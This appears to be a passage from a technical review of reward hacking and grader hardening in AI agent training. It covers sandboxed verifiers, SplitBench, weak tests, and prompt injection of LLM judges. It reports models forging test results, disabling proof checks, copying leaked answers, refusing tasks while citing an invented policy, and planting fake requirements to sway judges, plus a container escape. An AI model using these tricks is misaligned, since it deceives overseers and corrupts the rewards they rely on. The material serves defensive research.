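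Hu and colleagues then removed the source and had clean models learn from one another's code in a chain. Let *x*ₜ be the share of hacks among the passing programs at step *t*, and let each model see *k* of these programs. Let *θ* be the probability that a model submits a hack after seeing exactly one, and *u* the probability that it passes after seeing none. If hacks are rare, a model sees one with a probability of about *k* *x*ₜ, so hacks make up about *k* *θ* *x*ₜ of all submissions. Dividing by the share that pass gives

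*x*ₜ₊₁ ≈ (*k* *θ* / *u*) *x*ₜ

Hacking spreads if the factor in brackets is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.625 on tasks that models pass 80 percent of the time and 2 on tasks they pass 25 percent of the time. Hacking spreads more easily on harder tasks because there are fewer honest solutions among the passing programs. The formula assumes that models see a random sample of passing programs and never hack without an example.

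The experiments broadly fit this account. Over the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally made hacks a smaller share of the solutions. On hard tasks, however, several chains kept producing hacks after the source was gone, and the early-exit hack became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Code comments justifying the exploit also became more frequent and more persuasive in those chains.

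How often this happens outside the laboratory is unknown. Both sources had read documents about the testing environment and then trained on a leaky test suite. Sources that had gone through only one of these steps caused almost no direct spread.

Every model tested hacked less often when asked to check its own code, but most still submitted some hacks. A separate LLM reviewer blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions. Most reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the code had passed the leaky tests.

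## How well does grading on a separate machine hold up?

Grading the artifact on a separate machine is the obvious remedy for tampering on a shared one, but the tests still have to run the agent's code there. The design of the grading setup determines what that code can reach.

Houlamy and colleagues compared several grading frameworks before they proposed their own, SplitBench. The table lists five designs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

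| Where the agent's code runs during grading | Example | What the design protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container where the agent worked | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tests that arrive after the agent stops | Every tool, file and process the agent could change |
| A fresh container, with the score read from the test log | SWE-bench | Tools and files outside the patch | The log, which the patch can falsify |
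| A separate verifier that receives only listed files | DeepSWE | The agent's container can't affect the tests | The tests and answers, which sit beside the running code |
| A separate verifier that runs the code under a restricted account | Rewardkit Worker | The verdict and, through file permissions, the answers | The answers, if the permissions or the operating system fail |
| A container that never holds the answers | SplitBench | The answers and the verdict | Weak tests and answers that are already public |

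### Fresh containers and separate verifiers

Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, use Harbor, a framework for running agent tasks in containers. In Harbor's basic design, a task's test script writes the score to a file inside the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs this script in the agent's container, so the script relies on whatever tools the agent left there. METR's Task Standard also grades in the agent's container, but runs the agent and the scoring code under different user accounts.

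The SWE-bench software applies the agent's patch in a fresh container, so nothing the agent changed outside the patch carries over. But it reads the verdict from the test log, and a patch can print passing lines there, according to a note in the source code. The software catches these lines only if the test command also exits with an error.

In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added an option to run the tests in a second sandbox, separate from the agent's. The task's author lists the files to copy across, and everything else, including running processes, stays behind. DeepSWE uses this option, but it applies the agent's patch in the second sandbox, so any file the patch adds is present when the tests run.

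Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much a separate verifier helps. They took 419 exploits from public agent runs, covering 178 task packages, and worked out which ones each of six isolation measures would have made impossible. A separate verifier would have removed each of four weaknesses from 82 to 95 percent of the packages exposed to it: hidden material the agent could read, grading files it could control, undeclared files that reached the grader, and scores from an untrusted source. Running the agent without administrator rights would have removed about half of the exposure for the first two. Blocking network access would have removed only 2 percent, because most of the exploits were local.

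None of the six measures helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass, or with tests that accept incorrect work. The estimate also assumes that an agent blocked from one route won't find another.

Two exploits from Terminal-Bench 3 succeeded despite a separate verifier. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. Its source file turned off the check that makes a Lean proof trustworthy, and the verifier rebuilt the project as submitted and gave it full marks. The verifier was designed on the assumption that a submission couldn't change the checker's settings. In the other, the agent had to work out which customer records belonged together. It downloaded the hidden answers from the task's public repository and copied its groups from them, so the file it submitted was correct.

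### What an attacker can do after reading the verifier

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines a separate verifier with automatic repairs. The system runs a reference solution, lists the files the solution changes, and uses that list to decide what to copy into the verifier's sandbox. One model then reads the verifier's code and looks for a way to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second model repairs the verifier or shortens the list of files. The system accepts a repair only if a review finds no weakened checks, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh agent can still solve the task. The cycle repeats up to 15 times.

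GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks, with three attempts per task. The next table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt.

| What the attacker knew | Original task | After separation | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The task and a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The task and the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

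Separation alone did little against an attacker that had read the verifier. It was far more effective against known exploits, most of which depend on altering tools in a shared container. After separation, an attacker given a list of these exploits was less successful than one without the list, perhaps because it tried methods that no longer worked.

One task, a bug fix in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why the repairs took so many rounds. At first, the agent's test files could replace the real ones, so the system stopped copying the agent's test files. The agent's code then disabled a comparison function that the tests imported from another library. When the system wrote its own comparison function, the agent's code overwrote that too, because the tests and the agent's code ran in the same program. Later attacks fabricated answers, skipped tests and exited early. Opus 5 failed in all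 three attempts to attack the final version, but succeeded in all three against a version that the system had repaired only once, based on attacks collected in advance.

Houlamy and colleagues point out that this design still computes the verdict where the agent's code runs. That weakness can't explain the whole 63 percent, because Zeng and colleagues also count an attack as successful if it exploits a test that checks too little. Their results don't separate the two causes.

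The Rewardkit Worker lets a grader run the agent's code outside the testing program, under a restricted account in the verifier's container, so the code no longer reports its own result. Rewardkit is Harbor's package for writing graders. Harbor's developers proposed the Worker in October 2026, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it.

According to Houlamy and colleagues, three weaknesses remain. The expected answers are in the same container, protected only by file permissions and the operating system. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust, and a grader that relies on the submitted program's exit code will still accept a false success. A task's test cases all share one container, so one case can affect the next.

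### How SplitBench keeps the answers away

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues introduced in November 2026, separates running the tests from judging the results. One of its tasks comes from DeepSWE and concerns ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to add a step to the language's slices, so that `"abcdef"[::2]` takes every second letter and returns "ace". The grading works as follows:

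1. The agent edits the ABS interpreter in its own container. It can try out expressions there, but it has no access to the expected answers.
2. After the agent stops, SplitBench compares the files in the interpreter's repository with the originals. The changed source files form the *candidate*, which is SplitBench's term for the artifact. Test files, compiled programs and running processes stay behind.
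3. SplitBench copies the candidate onto a clean copy of the original environment, builds the interpreter and saves the result.
4. For each *case*, a test or group of tests that run together, SplitBench starts a fresh evaluation environment from the saved build. The *oracle*, a trusted program outside this environment, sends in the expression `"abcdef"[::2]`. It keeps the expected value, "ace", to itself.
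5. An *adapter*, a small program inside the evaluation environment, runs the expression and returns whatever comes out.
6. SplitBench checks the size and format of the reply.
7. The oracle compares the reply with "ace" and decides whether the case passes.

The full task has 109 inputs from 12 of the benchmark's original tests, arranged in four cases. If *y*ₜ is the expected answer in case *t* and *o*ₜ is the reply, the score in the simplest form is

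*S* = 1 if *o*ₜ = *y*ₜ for every *t*, and 0 otherwise

The agent's code can take over the evaluation environment, replace the adapter and send any reply *o*ₜ. But it never receives the correct answer *y*ₜ, so a false reply helps only if it happens to match. A forged report that every test passed has no effect, because the oracle accepts only "ace".

The oracle's code can be public as long as the expected answers and a random seed stay secret. If a test uses random inputs, the oracle generates them from the seed, so the agent can't prepare for them. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a failure. Some tasks don't require running the agent's code. In a chess task, for instance, the agent writes the best moves to a file, and the oracle only reads it.

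Houlamy and colleagues made one large exception for regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Most DeepSWE tasks include these tests, sometimes thousands of them, and in 87 of the 112 converted tasks SplitBench accepts the original test program's report on them. An agent could therefore add the requested feature, break something else and hide the damage.

### Converting existing benchmarks

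Claude Opus 5.5 agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. One agent wrote each conversion and another looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including security problems in 67.

To check that the converted tasks still graded correctly, Houlamy and colleagues had two other models attempt them and ran both graders on the same files. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7 percent. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed the test files or added broken tests of its own, which SplitBench ignored. In the last, the program's result depended on timing, so it passed on some runs but not others.

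The agreement figure leaves out one kind of error, which is that two conversions refused some submissions for containing symbolic links (files that point to other files). In training, such a fault would penalise good work.

Of the 22 tasks that didn't convert, 14 conflicted with SplitBench's design. Five needed special privileges or access to system paths, four set a speed target, three required a running process such as a server, and two produced results that weren't in files SplitBench could copy. The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as being too large or having a reference solution that didn't pass the task's own tests.

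Speed targets are hard for any separate grader to check, because the agent's code has to run while the grader measures it. Zeng and colleagues moved the timing into a separate process for KernelBench, a benchmark of fast programs for graphics chips. Even then, the agent's program in one task computed the right answer once, stored it and returned the stored copy during the timed runs. The repair was to give each run a new input. After all the repairs, Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts on KernelBench when it could read the verifier.

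### How SplitBench did under attack

Each conversion came with attacks written for that task. The original graders accepted 230 of these 429 attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence in its favor, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only if it rejected all of its own attacks. The original graders' result is more informative, since it shows how easily they accept tampering.

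A stronger test used Claude Opus 5.5 as an attacker, with instructions to pass each task without solving it. The model made one attempt per task at each of two knowledge levels. At the limited level, it had the task and a description of SplitBench. At the full level, it also had the adapter and the oracle's code, but not the hidden answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

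| Result of the attack | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

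One of the conversion errors was a comment in an oracle's code that revealed the answer to the chess task. In the three faked implementations, the agent's code ran inside the adapter's process and produced acceptable replies without doing the work the task asked for. One task was to add certain statistics to a software library, and the agent's code passed the calls to another library that already had them.

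The attacker with full knowledge beat SplitBench in 25 percent of completed attempts, compared with 63 percent for the verifier of Zeng and colleagues. The designs account for only part of this difference. SplitBench's attacker was not given the answers, whereas an attacker that reads an ordinary verifier also sees any answers written into the tests. The benchmarks also differ, and most of SplitBench's tasks come from DeepSWE, where the attacker rarely succeeded. On Terminal-Bench alone, the full-knowledge attacker passed at least 30 of the 68 converted tasks, or 44 percent, mostly through weak tests.

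The test didn't cover escapes from the container, attacks on SplitBench's network software or attacks on the host machine, because the instructions ruled them out. SplitBench assumes that agents can't escape their containers. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents used a public flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container and take control of the host machine. A similar exploit would defeat every boundary in SplitBench's current version.

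### What weak tests let through

A converted task keeps the original tests, so it also keeps their weaknesses. Attackers exploited weak tests in 29 of the 68 Terminal-Bench tasks and 5 of the 112 DeepSWE tasks. In one task, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, but the test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file with every number below ten million. In another, a one-pixel image submitted in place of a full picture got a passing similarity score. The original graders accepted 40 of the 47 submissions that passed by exploiting weak tests, and rejected the other seven for reasons unrelated to the attack.

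Weak tests also pass flawed work from agents that weren't told to cheat. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined 4,487 passing attempts by frontier models on five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an LLM looked for requirements that the code might violate and wrote new tests for them. A test counted against the attempt only if it met three conditions:

- it checked something the task required
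- the reference solution passed it
- the attempt failed it

By this standard, 34.4 percent of the passing attempts were wrong. Counting them as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6 to 33.2 percent.

One of the flawed passes was on the ABS slicing task. The task also covers assignment to a slice, so `a[::-1] = a` should reverse a list. If *a* is [1, 2, 3], the result should be [3, 2, 1]. The agent's code copied the items one at a time within the same list, so it overwrote the 3 before copying it and produced [1, 2, 1]. The official tests only assigned from a separate list, where this error can't happen. SplitBench would pass the same code because it uses the same tests.

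The 34.4 percent figure depends on an LLM's reading of what each task requires. A second LLM reviewed the tests and rejected those that went beyond the instructions, but it could share the first one's mistakes. The method also checks only for undeserved passes, so it can't correct a benchmark that fails good work.

If a score is the sum of merit, bias, leak and noise, grading on a separate machine reduces the leak, but a weak test adds to the bias, which breaks the second separation condition. Zeng and colleagues' repairs correct some of this bias by changing the tests, which SplitBench deliberately leaves alone. A developer could repair the tests and then convert the task, but neither group has tried this.

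### When the grader has to look around

Some work can't be graded by comparing its outputs with expected ones. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks with vague requests such as "Make this faster". An LLM grader reads the agent's transcript, inspects and runs its code, and marks the attempt against a hidden rubric. The rubric covers the final report as well as the code, so an attempt can fail because the agent made a false claim about what it tested.

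The grader works in the agent's own container, the weakest position in the table. To compensate, Heiner and colleagues use the following safeguards:

| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the rubric or an existing fix | The rubric arrives after the agent stops, and the repository's later history is missing |
| The agent or grader uses outside services | Both can reach only the server that runs their model |
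| The agent alters the tests | Test output is evidence for the grader, not a score, and the grader sees the agent's changes |
| Output imitates the grader's instructions | Tags mark it as material from the container |
| Processes or instruction files remain | The software stops the processes, and the grader ignores the files |
| The agent hides its edits | The software that records changes doesn't trust the repository's settings |
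| The agent forges a grade | The grade comes directly from the grader's output, and the software checks that the grader program is the official release |
| Other tampering | The software flags altered system packages, existing score files and similar signs |

Each safeguard addresses a known attack, but SplitBench assumes the agent controls the whole environment. Heiner and colleagues report no attacks against their safeguards, so the safeguards' strength is unknown. They did compare three candidate graders with software engineers on ordinary attempts. The graders agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86 percent of 293 verdicts, about as often as a second engineer did. GPT-6 Sol, the grader the benchmark uses, wasn't one of the three.

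Some of the grading could move to a fresh container, where the grader would inspect a copy of the files with clean tools. That would remove leftover processes and altered system packages, but not text in the files meant to influence the grader. It would also lose any running service that the task required.

### Costs and use in training

Developers already train on tasks in Harbor's format. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to use them with the company's training library, and Thinking Machines' *Harbor RL* describes training on tasks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and computing the reward from the tests. A flaw in such a benchmark's grader can therefore produce wrong rewards during training.

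Preparing the tasks costs little compared with a large training run. Converting a task to SplitBench cost a median of about $10 at public prices. All 180 conversions cost about $3,000, so 10,000 similar tasks would cost about $167,000, or about 1.7 cents per attempt if training made 1,000 attempts at each task. Zeng and colleagues' repairs averaged between $1.45 and $4.42 per task, depending on the benchmark. Finding weak tests can also be fairly cheap. On three of the five benchmarks, a version of TestJack that audits a random sample of attempts and reuses the resulting tests found 72.4 percent of the flawed passes at 15.4 percent of the cost.

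SplitBench has to start extra containers every time it grades an attempt. In a hypothetical training step with 256 tasks, eight attempts per task and four cases per task (as in the slicing task), it would start 8,192 evaluation environments, plus those that copy and build the candidates. These can run in parallel, and Harbor already recommends spreading agent runs over many cloud sandboxes because each run is slow. A separate verifier needs only one extra sandbox per attempt, so it adds less overhead when tasks have many cases.

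Training also tests a grader harder than a benchmark does, because a policy makes many attempts and learns from any that succeed. After Zeng and colleagues' repairs, an attacker that knew only the task succeeded in 12.1 percent of attempts, but it beat 17.6 percent of the tasks at least once in three tries. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier, but it gradually learns from its rewards which tricks work. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the repairs during training as the policy improves, but they leave this to future work.

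## Why can a grader with a clean context still be fooled?

A fresh session and a separate machine keep everything except the artifact away from the grader. But the policy wrote the artifact, and an LLM judge reads it in the same context as the grading instructions. The artifact's text can therefore change how the judge interprets the task as well as how it rates the work.

An artifact can earn a high score by being persuasive as well as by being good. If it sounds confident or praises itself, for instance, the judge may apply the right criteria too generously. The artifact can also contain text that changes what the judge takes the criteria to be, such as a false statement that the user wanted exactly two headings. Prompt injection of a judge works this way.

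Let *X̂* be the judge's understanding of the task, and *J* the way it turns this understanding and the artifact into a score:

*S* = *J*(*X̂*, *A*)

Ideally *X̂* depends only on the task *X*. If text in the artifact can alter it, the policy partly determines the standard for its own work. Persuading the grader and altering its criteria both break the second separation condition, and one sentence can have both effects. For example, "This response correctly refused the request" praises the response and also implies that refusing was the right answer.

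### Policies that learned to fool their judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what a policy learns from an LLM judge. To measure true quality, they used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a *gold-standard judge* whose scores from 0 to 9 counted as correct by definition. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, then trained policies against the smaller judges. A policy that had learned only to exploit its own judge should get low scores from the gold-standard judge.

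The smaller judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output a score without reasoning. Others learned from both the gold-standard judge's reasoning and its scores, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and were trained for up to 1,200 steps.

The judges without reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking. Most policies eventually got the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent it either.

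With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. The Llama policy raised its scores by refusing to do the work. In one case, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, and the policy refused, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a line that seemed to end the response, an assessment that called the refusal correct, and the text of an invented rule against writing essays. The gold-standard judge treated the rule as real, found nothing adversarial in the response, and gave it a 9. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout.

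The judges' agreement with the gold standard on fixed examples did not predict this. The next table shows that agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so perfect agreement is 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold standard | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold-standard judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
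| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The third and fourth judges agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally often but had opposite effects. This is likely because the judges that learned the gold-standard judge's reasoning also learned its weaknesses, so an output that fooled the small judge also fooled the large one.

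Self-preference can't explain the result, since the policy was a Llama model, its judge was a Qwen model, and the gold-standard judge was an OpenAI model. The judges' prompt had guardrails from the start. It placed the response between start and end markers, with instructions to treat everything between them as the response and to mark down any response crafted to get a high score. Liu and colleagues later rewrote the prompt to target the refusal strategy and added rules to the system prompt, which models learn to prioritize. The gold-standard judge still missed the strategy, although OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection in mind.

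The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6 percent against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and below o3 (92.4). It scored only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower than the Llama policy.

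In a smaller experiment, the judges picked the better of two responses instead of scoring one. A Llama policy trained this way scored 90.8 percent in creative writing and 86.2 percent on hard prompts, close to o3 on both. It answered the question, then restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. For example, when a user wanted a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds, the policy added that the answer must have two particular headings and end with the word "done". GPT-4.1 treated these as the user's own requirements (in the notation above, part of *X̂* came from *A*), followed them in its own trial answer, and marked the rival script down for ignoring them.

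### How training moves into the bias term

With no side channel, the sum from the start of this reference reduces to merit plus bias plus noise, *S* = *q* + *b* + *ε*. Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to health questions (all the numbers in this example are made up). A careful answer has a merit of 6 and a hasty one a merit of 4. A hasty answer that praises itself also has a merit of 4, but the judge adds 3 points for the praise. In a simple model of training, the share of each kind after an amount of training *t* is

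share(*t*) ∝ share(0) · exp(*S* · *t*)

| Amount of training | Careful | Hasty | Hasty with praise | Average merit | Average bias | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| *t* = 1 | 57% | 17% | 26% | 5.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *t* = 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 4.2 | 2.7 | 6.9 |

At first the policy improves because careful answers replace hasty ones. Then self-praising answers replace the careful ones, and answer quality falls below its starting level while the grader's score keeps rising.

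Random grading errors do much less damage than consistent ones because the policy can't learn to produce them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a run in which the rewards for 40 percent of the questions were reversed. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent after clean training. But when a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", a model ended with an accuracy of 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after clean training. Tolerance of random errors varies, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of the rewards reversed.

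In the planted-bias experiment by Wang and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit the judge in six of eight settings. Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. After training on instruction-following tasks with a bonus for self-praise, Qwen3-4B scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, it scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it.

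Wang and colleagues then tested whether an LLM agent could find the training step when the hacking began. The agent saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and scores from each stage of training, but not the clean score or the planted bias. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what the shortcut was and narrowed down when it began. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs and dated its onset to within 20 steps on average. Two monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six, even when one of them could see the scores, because a single self-praising answer doesn't look suspicious. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

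### Near-empty answers that pass

Other judges share the flaw of the one that rewarded bare openers such as "Solution". *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested ten such strings on a range of judges that had a reference answer for comparison. The next table shows how often some of the judges accepted these strings as correct answers to factual and common-sense questions.

| Judge | A colon | "Thought process:" | Most successful string |
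|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

To retrain the judge, the researchers took 20,000 model answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the ten test strings was among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of strings to reject. It also matched human verdicts about as well as the best judges tested. Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped substantially.

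Newer judges vary widely in how easily such strings fool them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a 2026 model, accepted a lone opening brace as an answer on 84.7 percent of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2 percent. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each string at most 1.5 percent of the time. A judge can therefore resist the published strings and still be fooled often by a different one. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searches for such strings in the judge's own output probabilities. It raised the false acceptance rate above 90 percent in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, though they treat that as an upper bound.

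### Which loophole will a policy find?

A judge's weakness matters in training only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often the starting policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

exposure = *N* · *p* · *a*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per training step (256 in their runs), *p* is the share of attempts that show the pattern, and *a* is the judge's acceptance rate. With made-up numbers, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of attempts and passes 60 percent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5 percent and passes 90 percent of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

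The policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced any of the 14 patterns by itself. They fine-tuned it to produce each pattern at one of three low rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges. It exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In six further runs with only two planted patterns, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and got the pattern right every time.

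Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. Other successes were rare on these problems, and GRPO gave an exploit that the grader accepted about 2.6 times the weight it gave one on easy problems.

When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the pattern that had won an earlier run, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, with a different pattern. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

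This check takes little effort to run before training, but it covers only patterns developers already know to look for. The refusal strategy in the Llama policy took hundreds of steps to emerge, so a sample from the starting policy might not have contained it. The test also used only one small policy with planted habits, and without those habits the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

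Sometimes the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric itself is flawed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates judge errors from rubric flaws in medical and scientific tasks. With weak judges, the gains in training didn't carry over to a panel of stronger judges from other model families. Training with stronger judges reduced the exploitation, but answers still became more complete while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance got worse. Rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain, so an answer can gain points by adding material and loses few for adding something false.

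*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics written by language models. Each task included a packet of evidence and required a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. One required a definite probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the packet contained no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no figure was possible scored 36.

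Claude Opus 5 wrote the answers meant to exploit each rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. An exploit counted as successful if its answer *A*\* scored at least as high as an honest answer *A*₀ under the rubric *r*, and also broke a hidden list of what the evidence allowed:

*J*(*A*\*, *r*) ≥ *J*(*A*₀, *r*), and *A*\* breaks the list

Depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics, 8 to 26 percent of 150 tasks were open to such an exploit. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, 36 to 98 percent were. Rubrics based on the hidden list were never exploitable on those 45 tasks, so the tasks can't be the whole problem. Telling three models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped, but 22 to 49 percent of the hard tasks were still exploitable.

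These rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers against the list. On the same rubrics, answers and scores, the exploitation rate was 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 66.7 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues don't know which checker is most accurate.

A developer can also look for exploitable flaws in a rubric before training and fix them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

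The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written in one step and 74.0 percent for the best alternative method. The number of criteria barely grew. When the attacking model only described possible defects without writing an answer that had them, accuracy was 71.7 percent.

Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the judge was GPT-4.1, which the Llama policies had fooled. The lead held after corrections for length and style, which rules out the simplest kinds of hacking but not a strategy like the invented policy.

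### How far the defences go

Markers around untrusted text can keep a judge from reading an artifact as a separate message, provided the software prevents forged markers. The judge can still be swayed by the artifact's content. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in prompt injection tests on five LLM judges, an attack that adapted to the judge succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time. Filters for unusual text, instructions and harmful content each let many attacks through, and 42.1 percent still succeeded with all the defences combined. Attacks through the system prompt worked much better than attacks through user content. A policy's artifact normally goes in user content, so a policy is in a weaker position than some of these attackers.

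Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry only about two effective votes, because they make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ*, a standard formula for the effective number of votes from *n* judges is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*)

which gives about 2 for nine judges when *ρ* is 0.44. A panel should still catch quirks that its members don't share, such as Qwen3.6's weakness for an opening brace, provided that one rejection is enough to fail an answer. But the refusal strategy fooled judges from two developers, and an earlier experiment showed that a policy can learn to satisfy three judges at once.

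A second judge can also be used to detect problems instead of contributing to the score. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge. This comparison would have caught the policies trained without reasoning judges, but it could easily have missed the Llama policy that refused, because both judges' scores rose together.

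Hiding the rubric offers little protection over a long training run. The policies in Liu and colleagues' experiments saw only the user's instruction and were trained on the scores, yet they still found ways to fool the judge. Varying the rubric is more promising. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training agents that use tools, picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't fit a single wording. That should help against tricks that depend on the wording, but the refusal strategy still worked under several rewritten prompts. Varying the rubric's content may help more. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of Qin and colleagues' 45 hard tasks, 27 tasks got a mix of exploitable and sound rubrics. An answer that exploits one rubric might therefore fail another, though Qin and colleagues didn't test rubrics in combination.

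The remaining option is to check the artifact's claims against something the policy didn't write. *AgentTune* caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. The cap stops wholly ungrounded answers, but a single shared word avoids it. A judge given a complete list of the platform's real rules, and told to accept no others, could have checked the claim about the invented policy.

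In one of Wahi's early systems, a model rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to human ones. The model replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned text without ratings. The software filled in a default of 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric. In Wahi's current design, a change that fails a mechanical check can't go through even if an LLM approves it. Rewriting the judge's rubric over six rounds soon stopped helping, and the only reliable gain came from constraining the order of the judge's output.

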